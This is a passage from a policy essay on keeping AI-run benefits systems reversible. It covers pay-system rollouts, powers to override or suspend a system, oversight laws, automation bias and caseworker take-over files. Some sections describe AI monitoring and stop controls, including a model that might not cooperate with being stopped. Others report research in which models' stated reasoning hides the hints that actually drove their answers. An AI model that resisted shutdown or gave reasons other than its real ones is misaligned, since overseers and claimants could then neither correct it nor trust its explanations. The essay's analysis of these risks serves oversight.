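The weighted average let good scores elsewhere offset doubts about whether the government could run the system at all. An agency deciding whether to put a system into use should require a pass on every essential point. In this case the decision was only to continue building and testing. *Government moves forward with Dayforce*, a page by PIPSC, a union of public-service professionals, quotes the assessment's warning that the result did not mean "readiness to implement now".

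The government has also begun the comparison it skipped with Phoenix. The first round started in November 2025 and compared gross and net pay from both systems for the same employees and pay periods, according to the Government of Canada's progress report *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). A second round, with more employees, was due to run from April to June 2026. The report says the tests helped confirm that Dayforce calculates pay correctly, but gives no error counts. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* reports that by August 2026 the department had begun testing with real employee data and had promised parallel pay runs before the full launch.

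Error rates from such runs need careful interpretation, because a small error rate per payment can affect many people over a year. The department reports that average pay accuracy under Phoenix had reached 98.4% by the end of 2025. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) notes that 29% of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in the 2024–25 financial year. The periods and measures differ, but the two figures are compatible. If each of 26 fortnightly payments had a 1.6% chance of being wrong, about 34% of employees would have at least one wrong payment in a year. A benefits agency that pays people regularly should therefore set an error limit per person per year as well as per payment.

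#### The January 2026 decision

The original plan was to finish the move by 2034. In January 2026, the department brought the date forward to 31 March 2031, partly to limit the complexity and cost of running two pay systems for years. The project's preliminary cost estimate was about $4.2 billion, excluding individual departments' own costs of moving. The progress report puts spending on the current pay applications and their IT support at $252.5 million in 2025–26. Retiring them three years earlier could save several hundred million dollars, although some of the current spending pays for improvements and would not have continued at the same rate.

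The Office of the Auditor General of Canada warned that the shorter schedule leaves less time to test and stabilise Dayforce, to clear old pay requests before they carry errors into the new system, and to train staff. Phoenix executives took similar risks when they shortened the time between waves. However, the Dayforce schedule still leaves about four years between the first departments and the last.

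The faster schedule may even make it easier to go back to Phoenix. The supplier could stop supporting Phoenix as early as 2036. Under the old plan, the last departments to move would have had only about two years to return to it while it was still supported, and now they would have about five. The extra time would help only if the government kept Phoenix running after the last move, and it says it plans to run both systems only until then.

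Public Services and Procurement Canada is already undoing some of the 2016 reorganisation. In January 2026, it began a pilot that moves pay advisors back into departments, starting with itself and Shared Services Canada, according to its *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2026). The Miramichi centre uses an AI assistant for routine tasks, and an advisor must approve each case. In the four weeks to 25 March 2026, automation of all kinds processed 25,000 of the centre's 104,000 completed transactions. The centre still had 92,000 requests more than a year old.

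### Universal Credit: a rollout that changed course

The UK took a slower route with Universal Credit, which combines six benefits into one. It opened in April 2013 in one area near Manchester, for single jobseekers with simple claims. The government had planned a national launch that October and completion in 2017. Early in 2013, the body that reviews major government projects raised serious concerns, and the government stopped to redesign the programme. In September 2013, the National Audit Office reported that the welfare department had written off £34 million of new software.

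Everyone else stayed on the old benefits while the department built a second digital system. It tested this system in the London borough of Sutton from November 2014 and kept the first one running elsewhere for simple claims. It took the same approach in July 2019, when it began moving people off the old benefits with a pilot in Harrogate, limited to 10,000 people. It suspended the pilot when the pandemic began and resumed moving people in 2022.

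The slow pace limited how many people each fault could affect, but it didn't protect those already in the new system. In 2017, about a quarter of new claimants did not receive their full payment on time.

The government could adjust Universal Credit, but abandoning it became steadily harder. By 2018 the National Audit Office had concluded that there was no practical alternative to continuing, because returning to the old benefits would be complex and expensive after so many changes to jobcentres. Millions of people were still receiving the old benefits then. An agency can't assume it can go back just because the old system is still running. Before each increase in the AI system's share of claims, the agency should move a batch of claims back to caseworkers and measure how long the decisions take.

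## Rules and powers to override or switch off a system

An agency can plan a test that moves a batch of claims back to caseworkers, but someone also needs the authority to take work away from the system at once if it starts refusing valid claims. The agency should separate three powers. An *override* replaces the system's decision in a single case. A *suspension* stops the system for all cases while the function continues by other means. Ending the delegation removes the function from the system permanently.

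For the hypothetical benefits agency, the powers might look like this:

| Power | Who holds it | Evidence needed | How fast it must work | Claims in progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The caseworker handling the claim | A reason specific to that claim | Before the decision takes effect | The caseworker's decision replaces the system's |
| Suspension | A duty officer outside the project | A warning sign agreed in advance | Within minutes | The fallback takes over, urgent claims first |
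| Ending the delegation | The minister or the head of the agency | A review, a court ruling or a change of policy | Within weeks or months | All move to the new arrangement on a set date |

An agency that can only override individual decisions has to correct errors one at a time while the system makes more. If officials can only end the delegation, they may hesitate for weeks over a fault that warranted a two-day suspension.

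### Overriding one decision

A caseworker who thinks the system's refusal is wrong should be able to change it by recording a short reason. If they must first prove that the system is faulty or get a manager's signature, accepting the refusal will be easier. Speed targets also discourage overrides, because overriding a decision takes longer than accepting it.

When a caseworker overrides the system, the software should keep that decision until the facts of the case change. Suppose the system recalculates every benefit award each month and refuses a family because it finds no payslip. A caseworker accepts an employer's letter as proof of income and overrides the refusal. If the software doesn't keep the caseworker's decision, it will refuse the family again the next month because there is still no payslip.

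An override helps only the family whose file a caseworker opens, so the agency should also track how often caseworkers override the system. If they normally change 3% of decisions but change 9% one week, the agency should tell the duty officer that day.

### Suspending the system

The duty officer should be able to suspend the system alone, at any hour, without risking their career. Restarting it should be harder, requiring an explanation of the fault, a repair, a new test and a second person's agreement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a suspension of this kind. During limited internal use, a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access. A benefits agency has less time for these steps because claimants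 are waiting.

Proving a fault can take months, so the agency needs to agree in advance on what will trigger a suspension. Suppose it accepts serious errors in 0.1% of claims. Ten caseworkers re-decide a random sample of 250 claims each week, and the duty officer suspends the system if they find two or more serious errors. At the accepted error rate, this would cause a false alarm about once every 38 weeks. If the error rate rose to 1%, the check would have a 71% chance of triggering a suspension in the first week and 92% within two. Suspending at the first serious error would detect faults sooner, but it would cause a false alarm about every four or five weeks. The agency can use a more sensitive trigger if its fallback works well.

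An agency can also suspend only part of a system. If the fault affects refusals, the agency could stop those and let the system keep approving claims, provided the supplier built separate switches for the two.

When the system is stopped, claims will be at every stage of processing. Staff should pass unfinished claims to the fallback, hold back unsent refusal letters, and continue regular payments. They also have to review decisions already issued. If an update caused the fault six weeks earlier, they would have 60,000 decisions to review and should start with the refusals.

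### Ending the delegation

Once a suspension protects claimants, the agency can take more time to decide whether to end the delegation. The minister or the head of the agency should make that decision, because it affects budgets, jobs and the supplier's contract. If a law requires automated decisions, the legislature may have to change it. The agency should set a date by which someone must either restart the system or end the delegation, so that a temporary suspension doesn't last for years.

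Claims in progress need a common transfer date. Otherwise, two families who applied on the same day may face different procedures because one file moved faster. Appeals against the system's decisions will continue after it is switched off, and the agency will need someone who can defend those decisions or concede that they were wrong.

### What existing rules require

Four sets of rules deal with some of these powers. The table shows what each demands, ignoring exemptions.

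| Rule | A person | A way or duty to stop | A working fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Someone able to override the output | Yes | No |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Oversight, with review and appeal when appropriate | Yes | No |
| Canada's directive (2023 text) | A human final decision at higher impact levels | No express duty | A continuity plan at higher impact levels |
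| New York's law, as first enacted | Continued human review | Only after an assessment found bias | No |

#### European Union

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to suspend use if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

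The Act classifies systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. It exempts systems used only for military, defence, national security or research purposes. Systems that do a narrow supporting task, such as sorting documents, can also fall outside the high-risk rules if they do not profile people.

These duties do not yet bind a benefits agency. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

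#### United States

The White House budget office, OMB, set the federal rules in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). High-impact uses must meet minimum practices, which include testing, monitoring, human oversight and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they followed these practices. If a use does not meet them, "the agency must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies must also provide a fail-safe that limits serious harm, but only "when practicable" and consistent with their existing practices.

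The memo does not apply to AI used as a component of a national security system. Intelligence agencies and small, temporary pilots that an agency's chief AI officer has certified are exempt from the high-impact practices. Software that only follows rules written by people doesn't count as AI. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if it would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must renew each waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary.

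The less an agency can do without a system, the stronger its case for a waiver on that ground to keep using it. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers, for example, can truthfully argue that stopping a faulty system would impede critical operations. Karanicolas suggested in The Regulatory Review in 2025 that the Trump administration might be inclined to waive inconvenient requirements.

The duty to stop has survived one change of government. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, trace the Biden and Trump memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. When a commenter questioned whether OMB could order agencies to stop using AI, OMB (2024) defended the Biden memo by citing the AI in Government Act, among other authorities. But a future OMB director could replace the Trump memo, M-25-21, as easily as it replaced the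 Biden memo, and M-25-21 gives the public no rights enforceable in court.

#### Canada

Of the four, only the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* deals directly with what happens when the system is unavailable. At higher impact levels, its 2023 text requires recovery strategies and business continuity plans for such cases. It also provides that, at those levels, "the final decision must be made by a human". In the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the impact level depends partly on how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed.

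The directive's text sets no restoration time and requires no drill, so an untested contingency plan like the one for Phoenix might satisfy it even if the agency has no working fallback. A recovery strategy may also explain only how to restart the same system, which doesn't help if the agency withdrew that system for refusing valid claims.

The directive is broad, but it excludes systems in test environments and agents of Parliament such as the Auditor General. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive covers systems that only support an official's decision, and its definition includes rule-based software. The benefits agency's simple fallback would therefore need its own impact assessment. If the assessment put the fallback at a higher level, a person would have to make the final decision on each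 of the 500 urgent claims.

A further clause helps agencies return to an earlier version. A department that uses proprietary software must ensure that the supplier delivers every released version to it for safekeeping. A supplier that offers a closed model only over the internet would find this hard to do. GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on a Canadian government wiki that is also open to outside collaborators, shows that officials planned to publish another revision in late spring 2025, so anyone designing a system should check these clauses against the current text.

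#### New York

New York's LOADinG Act of December 2024 originally imposed the plainest duty of human review. Under *N.Y. State Tech. Law § 402*, agencies could not use an automated system for public assistance, or for decisions that materially affect people's rights or safety, unless it was "subject to continued and operational meaningful human review". Systems for other work, such as scheduling building maintenance, were exempt.

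That duty has probably been removed. The newsletter Byte Back reports that the governor signed amendments on 14 February 2025. The union NYSUT (2025) later described the amended law as still requiring human review, but Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act* reports that the accountability requirements "have since been repealed". A July 2025 copy of the next section, New York State's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 403*, still mentions human review, but it cites section 402 under a new title about disclosing tools used for employment decisions, which supports the Manhattan Institute's account.

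The law's job protections remain and now apply to most public employers in the state. They bar agencies from using automated systems in ways that displace workers or transfer their duties. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, presents these protections as an obstacle to automation. They may do more for reversibility than the lost review duty, because they keep people employed who could take the work back.

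None of the four rules requires an agency to show that a fallback works or how soon it would start. A legislature could require agencies that automate benefits to set a limit on interruptions and stay within it, as UK banks must.

### Whether people override

All four rules rely to some extent on a person who will disagree with the system when it is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges showed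 that it was wrong.

Professionals make similar mistakes. Dratsch and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) gave 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped but did not make radiologists reliable checkers, as even the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

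*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer trial of 44 doctors who had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor received six written cases and advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored about 73% for diagnosis, against 85% for the others. A good claims system would make errors in far fewer than half its cases, and reviewers who rarely see an error may be less alert.

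Evidence from government is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. This does not show that they would catch errors, since people can defer too much to both algorithms and experts.

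A software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caused its tool to show staff some wrong risk scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than correct ones. These workers also had information from the caller and from earlier records. A benefits caseworker who sees only the system's summary of a claim has much less information to check it against.

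#### Workload and training

Supporters of human review can reply that people fail when agencies give them too little time. Before automation, the benefits agency's 400 caseworkers had an average of 84 minutes for each claim in a 35-hour week. If the remaining 60 had to review all 10,000 of the system's decisions, they would have less than 13 minutes for each one, even if they did no other work. If 1% of the decisions were wrong, each caseworker would review about 167 claims a week, and on average fewer than two would contain errors.

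The agency could use the same hours better by having people review only refusals. If the system refuses a fifth of claims, each refusal could get about an hour. But caseworkers would miss wrongful approvals, so the agency would have to sample approvals to find them. It could also only spend an hour on each refusal while the 60 posts exist, and one US official has already called human review untenable for lack of resources.

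Training alone is a weaker answer. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review, concluded that people monitor automation less well when other tasks compete for their attention, that experts are affected too, and that instructions do not prevent automation bias. The kind of training may matter, though. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. This gives the agency a second reason to plant errors in caseworkers' queues, besides measuring how many they catch.

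### Can oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that such policies can do harm. He compared 41 of them with research on how people use algorithms and found that people were mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies therefore gave false reassurance. An agency could defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checked its decisions, and blame that person when a decision went wrong.

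Green proposes moving the burden of proof to the institution, rather than removing people and letting the system decide. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify that the algorithm suits the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review that justification. Before relying on its caseworkers as a safeguard, the benefits agency would have to publish how many planted errors they caught.

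Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, are more optimistic. They argue that "ethics sinks", arrangements in which nobody answers for a decision, result from how people design the system and the institution, not from AI itself. They recommend keeping clear lines of human accountability and ensuring that staff can verify that the system works correctly. This partly agrees with Green, because an arrangement in which caseworkers lack the time or information to verify decisions would not meet that standard.

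Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, raises a serious objection to placing heavier demands on institutions. She argues that reasonable safeguards become more rigid as they pass down a cautious bureaucracy, because every layer can refuse and nobody gains by accepting a risk. In one case, a policymaker told health researchers that programmes submitting data could not use "algorithms", a word that covers basic calculation. Pahlka also points out that the US Postal Service has used a form of AI to read addresses since the 1960s. Pausing it until the agency had met every demand of President Biden's executive order would have crippled mail delivery.

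The automation-bias researchers describe a busy caseworker who tends to let the system's decision stand, while Pahlka describes a compliance officer who will answer for any failure and so tends to block the system. An agency can have both problems, with too few overrides and too many delays in approving repairs. Stopping the postal address readers would do so much damage because there is no replacement at the same scale. Where a fallback works, officials can suspend a system on modest evidence without crippling the service.

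### A fast stop and a restored service

Technical stops can be quick. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, a monitoring system sends Control Room the number of the job to be stopped. The next time that job tries to run the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks it. The delay occurs because stored permissions take a moment to expire, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

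OpenAI published the wider arrangement in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to a Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the 35-second shutdown limit applies to research work. OpenAI's services for customers have separate arrangements, so a government customer cannot assume the same limit.

A model might not cooperate with being stopped, so the control must work without its cooperation. OpenAI's design meets this condition in principle, because the refusal happens in the software that runs the model. An agency can also add its own switch that cuts off the system's access to claims and payments and that only agency staff can operate.

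The 35 seconds begin only after someone, or an automatic monitor, has decided to act. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert about suspicious behaviour within 30 minutes, and that a run stops if staff cannot clear the alert in that time. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A subtle misreading of a benefit rule might not look suspicious, and the agency might learn of it only from appeals.

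Control Room also blocks all output if it fails. That is sensible in research, where an experiment can wait. In a benefits agency, a control designed this way would interrupt the service whenever it failed.

Suppose the agency's system decides claims evenly around the clock and begins to misread a rule. The agency takes two weeks to notice, 35 seconds to stop the system and three days to bring its fallback into full operation. The system decides 20,000 claims before anyone notices and less than one during the 35 seconds. About 4,300 more arrive while the fallback is starting. Noticing the fault a week earlier would spare 10,000 claims from the faulty system, while halving the stopping time would help almost nobody.

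## Records and reasons that let people take over

If the hypothetical benefits agency stops the system, its 60 caseworkers will have to take over thousands of unfinished claims they have never seen. The agency's records are good enough if any caseworker can open an unfamiliar file and continue it without the AI. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide for Australian government agencies, similarly says that when a system fails, a trained officer should be able to decide a case manually and explain the decision to the applicant.

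### The take-over file

Suppose a woman with irregular working hours applies for help with her rent on 3 March. The agency withdraws the system a week later. The caseworker who takes over her claim needs the following:

| Record | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and their sources | She earned £1,240 in February, according to a payslip she uploaded | The caseworker asks her for the same papers again |
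| Rule applied | Income limit for two people, in the version valid from 1 January | The caseworker applies the wrong limit |
| Reasons so far | The system left out her overtime pay because the overtime ended in January | The caseworker counts it and refuses the claim |
| Steps pending | The system asked her employer for another payslip on 5 March | Nobody chases the employer |
| Deadlines | An eviction hearing on 20 March | The decision comes too late |
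| System version | The model and instructions in use on each date | Nobody can tell whether a faulty update affected the claim |
| Human changes | An officer corrected the household size on 6 March, and why | The old mistake returns |

The facts should include evidence that the system disregarded. If a bank statement shows a second wage, the caseworker needs to know about it even if the system attributed it to someone else.

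The version of the rule matters because many claims concern past periods. The Ombudsman's guide notes that backdated decisions may require an earlier version of the rules, so a caseworker who decides a February claim in June may need the limit that applied in February.

Records of pending steps are the easiest to lose. A caseworker who takes over from a colleague can ask what the colleague was waiting for, but an AI system may keep that information in a task queue that disappears when the agency switches the system off. The system should update the case file after every step and store it on the agency's computers. The agency cannot rely on requesting summaries when it takes over, because by then the supplier may have gone bankrupt or the agency may have stopped trusting what the system writes.

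### Records for the whole function

A caseworker with a complete file still has to know how the agency works now. If officials change only the AI's instructions when the law changes, the manual from before automation goes out of date, so someone has to update a manual for staff at the same time. That manual should also list known faults and how to work around them.

Staff also make exceptions that are not in any manual. Caseworkers might accept a phone call from a hostel manager as proof of address, because hostel residents have no tenancy agreement. The agency can collect such exceptions by interviewing caseworkers before they leave and by reading the reasons they gave for overriding the system. The list will never be complete. Schmitz and Bryson cite older research on bureaucracies for the claim that no set of instructions can cover every case officials meet. The AI system may also have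 unwritten exceptions, if it consistently treats some kind of evidence in a way nobody asked for.

The last item is a list of connected systems, such as tax records and payments. It should state who runs each system, what data it sends and when, and what the terms in that data mean. The Ombudsman's guide gives "spouse" and "income" as examples of terms that systems may define differently. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's annual income evenly over the year, although their benefits had depended on what they earned each fortnight. A royal commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was unlawful.

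### What existing duties produce

Several laws already make agencies keep records or give reasons. Each covers part of what a caseworker needs.

| Duty | What it produces | What a caseworker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons in administrative law | Findings, evidence and the legal basis of a decision | Anything on claims not yet decided |
| Public-records law | Records of policies, procedures and decisions | Unwritten exceptions, and a file arranged for quick use |
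| EU AI Act, logging | Events that help to trace risks and changes in the system | The facts and reasons in each claim |
| EU AI Act, explanation | The AI's role and the main elements of a decision | Pending steps and deadlines |
| EU data-protection law | How the system used a person's data | The same, and usually everything if a person really decided |
| Australia's new privacy rule | A general description of automated decisions | Anything on an individual claim |

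#### Reasons and public records

The duty to give reasons comes closest to the take-over file. According to the Ombudsman's guide, a statement of reasons typically contains the decision, the findings of fact with an assessment of the evidence, the legal power used, why the officer preferred this outcome to the alternatives, and the ways to appeal. A printout of the result is not enough. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* explains that US law requires agencies to give their true reasons, not plausible justifications invented afterwards. Courts can check that an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record even when they cannot judge whether the decision was correct.

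Public-records law helps more with taking over the function as a whole. The US Federal Records Act, for example, requires agencies to document their policies, procedures, decisions and essential transactions. But an agency could comply by archiving every instruction it gave the model and still have no manual that a new caseworker could follow.

#### The EU's logs and explanations

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs are meant to help identify risks, detect substantial modifications and monitor how the system operates (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The article lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, so a benefits system could comply without recording why it refused anyone. The requirement takes effect in December 2027, along with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems.

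Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the agency. *Article 86*, in the European Commission's online copy (AI Act Service Desk), says the explanation covers "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the decision's main elements. The amending regulation from the Council of the EU (2026) and the European Parliament postponed the main high-risk duties but left Article 86 on the Act's general timetable, which began on 2 August 2026. It is unclear how much the right will help benefit claimants before December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then. Public bodies also have extra time for systems already in use, which may further delay the right's effect.

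Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, has published an argument that it remains secondary to data-protection law. The right to an explanation under data-protection law became stronger in February 2025, when the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a case from Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the judgment, states that the company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, and it may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims a trade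 secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the duty applies to automated decisions and is part of a person's right of access to their data. An agency can therefore wait until somebody asks for the information. After a withdrawal, the benefits agency would need it for thousands of claims at once.

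#### Australia after Robodebt

The Robodebt royal commission recommended that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The government consulted on one from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024). In July 2026, it gave the Attorney-General the task of developing the framework, as Pollock (2026) reports in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, proposed her own law in September. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she objects that for most of a year an algorithm made the final decisions on aged-care funding and no person could override wrong ones. OPAX's page tracking the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), lists it as before parliament. The page's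 machine-written summary mentions a duty to explain decisions to the people affected and a public register of systems.

Smaller changes have come sooner. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), from the office that drafts Australia's federal laws, says any law that authorises automated decisions should make a named office-holder, such as the minister or the head of the department, responsible for them. But the head of a department cannot explain the decision on one claim out of half a million without a good file. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details of automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025). Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, explains that the rule also covers software whose output is a key factor in a person's decision.

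Australia's Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to publish the rules and practices they use in decisions that affect the public. In October 2025, the information commissioner's office (OAIC) checked the websites of 23 agencies with legal power to automate decisions. Its report, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, found that four disclosed their use of automation in the required publications, and that none had published guidelines or policies on it. Some of the others may not automate anything, and agencies may have internal manuals. But a citizen or legislator could not tell from these websites whether anyone had written down how the work is done.

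### Why an audit log may not be enough

An auditor reads a log to find out which version of the system ran, which documents it opened and what it decided. A caseworker has to work out what should happen next. The log may record that the system sent a message at 14:02 on 5 March, but the caseworker needs to know that the message asked for a payslip and that the claim cannot proceed without it.

The Ombudsman's guide recommends an audit trail that exposes every element of a calculation and that users cannot alter. It allows the statement of reasons to omit such detail, and allows officers to edit the statement so that the applicant understands it. A take-over file resembles the statement of reasons, with links to the audit trail for anyone who needs to check a step.

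Reconstructing a claim from a log also takes time. If this added 30 minutes to the usual 84 per claim, the 60 caseworkers would decide about 1,100 urgent claims a week instead of 1,500.

Logs may not last long enough. The AI Act requires suppliers to keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The same minimum applies to agencies. Suspensions can last much longer. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that Australia was due to resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties in late October 2026, more than two years after it began suspending them over software errors and failures to implement the law. An agency should keep take-over files until every appeal and review has ended.

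### Can the AI write the reasons itself?

The easiest way to fill these files is to have the AI write them as it makes each decision. Staff can check facts and deadlines against the documents. Reasons are harder to check, because a model can write a convincing explanation of an answer it reached in some other way. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what determined the answer.

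Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a text that works through the problem before the answer. Researchers often test it by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint influenced it, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews such tests from 2023 and 2025 and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and exam questions with planted hints are unlike benefit claims, but claim files contain hints too. For example, a model might refuse a claim because an officer once wrote "possible fraud" in the margin, and then give the applicant's income as the reason.

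Other tests alter the model's reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments by Lanham and colleagues that removed the chain of thought, replaced it with meaningless filler or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, it probably did not depend on the reasoning. The two reviews differ on whether the larger models in these experiments were more or less faithful, so an agency should not assume that a more capable model gives more faithful reasoning.

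*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites some encouraging work from 2025, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. It also cites a 2026 study in which models often kept writing long after settling on an answer. A chain of thought may therefore be a better guide to a complicated income calculation than to a simple refusal.

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment, using only one kind of hint, in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones. The paper also reports that breaking a question into parts made reasoning more faithful. An agency could therefore have the system decide residence, household and income separately, with a reason for each. But a model can appear faithful and still leave out an important factor, and how often this happens varies sharply between models from different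 companies.

A more direct test is to change the fact that the model called decisive and see whether the answer changes. *Position* (2026) describes this method and suggests also using it in training to produce models whose reasoning is more faithful. Suppose the system refuses a claim and gives the reason that savings of £9,000 exceed a limit of £6,000. Engineers change the savings to £3,000 in a copy of the claim. If the system still refuses, something else probably influenced the decision. It may have been a second ground that was enough to justify refusal, so the engineers should change all the stated grounds together. They should also repeat each run, because a model's answers can vary by chance. The results would give the applicant the kind of information the EU court suggested, but the agency has to collect it while the system is still available.

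### Checking a reason whatever its origin

Defenders of AI-written reasons can reply that a caseworker doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer. If the file says a household was refused because it earned £1,900 against a limit of £1,700, the caseworker can check those figures against the payslips and the regulation. If they match, and nothing else in the file points the other way, the refusal is right however the reason was produced. People also decide by instinct and find their reasons afterwards.

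This reply works well for decisions that follow fixed rules but is weaker where the law requires judgement, as in OPC's examples of whether someone has made reasonable efforts or is a fit and proper person. Either outcome may be defensible in such cases, so a model influenced by applicants' surnames could attach a lawful reason to every refusal, and each file would pass the caseworker's check. The agency would discover the bias only by comparing many files or by rerunning cases with only the surname changed.

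A correct reason may also fall short of the law if it isn't the one behind the decision, since US courts require the actual reason and the EU court asks for the procedure actually applied. Such a reason can also mislead an investigation. If a faulty update made the system give too little weight to handwritten documents, but the refusals listed other grounds, staff who searched the stated reasons would not find the affected families.

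An agency can therefore let the AI draft reasons for its decisions, and people who take over can work from those drafts if they check them against the full evidence. The agency should not treat the drafts as proof of why the AI decided as it did.

### A check on 50 files

An auditor can test all this with 50 files, extending the test of exported data to the work itself:

1. The auditor draws 50 files at random from all those with work left to do, including appeals and awards due for review. Nobody at the agency or the supplier may tidy them first.
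2. Caseworkers who have never seen the files receive them without access to the AI or help from the supplier. For each one they write down the facts, the rule, the reasons so far, the next step and the deadline. Then they carry out that step.
3. A specialist compares their work with the original documents, including those the file doesn't mention. A file fails if the caseworker could not continue it in the normal time, took a wrong step or missed a deadline.
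4. For every refusal in the sample, engineers run copies of the claim through the system, first with the stated grounds changed and then with only the applicant's name changed.

At 84 minutes a file, the caseworkers' part takes 70 hours, or a week's work for two people. The auditor could accept up to two failures in steps 2 and 3. An agency with 2% unusable files would then pass about 92% of the time, and one with 10% about 11%. Even with no failures, up to about 6% of all files could be unusable, so the check will find common faults but often miss rare ones. If urgent claims are only a fifth of the files, the auditor should draw a separate sample of 50 from them.

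The auditor should report step 4 separately. If the system still refuses a claim after every stated ground has been removed, a caseworker may be able to continue working on the file, but the agency should correct any letter that gave those grounds for the refusal.

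## Keeping enough people able to do the work

Good files help only if enough people can work from them. If each caseworker decides 25 claims a week, the hypothetical benefits agency needs 80 caseworkers in full practice to decide its 2,000 urgent weekly claims without AI, and it has kept only 60. All 80 must be able to decide a claim from the original documents. Checking the AI's decisions may not train them well for this, because a checker starts with the AI's answer.

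### Four ways to keep people

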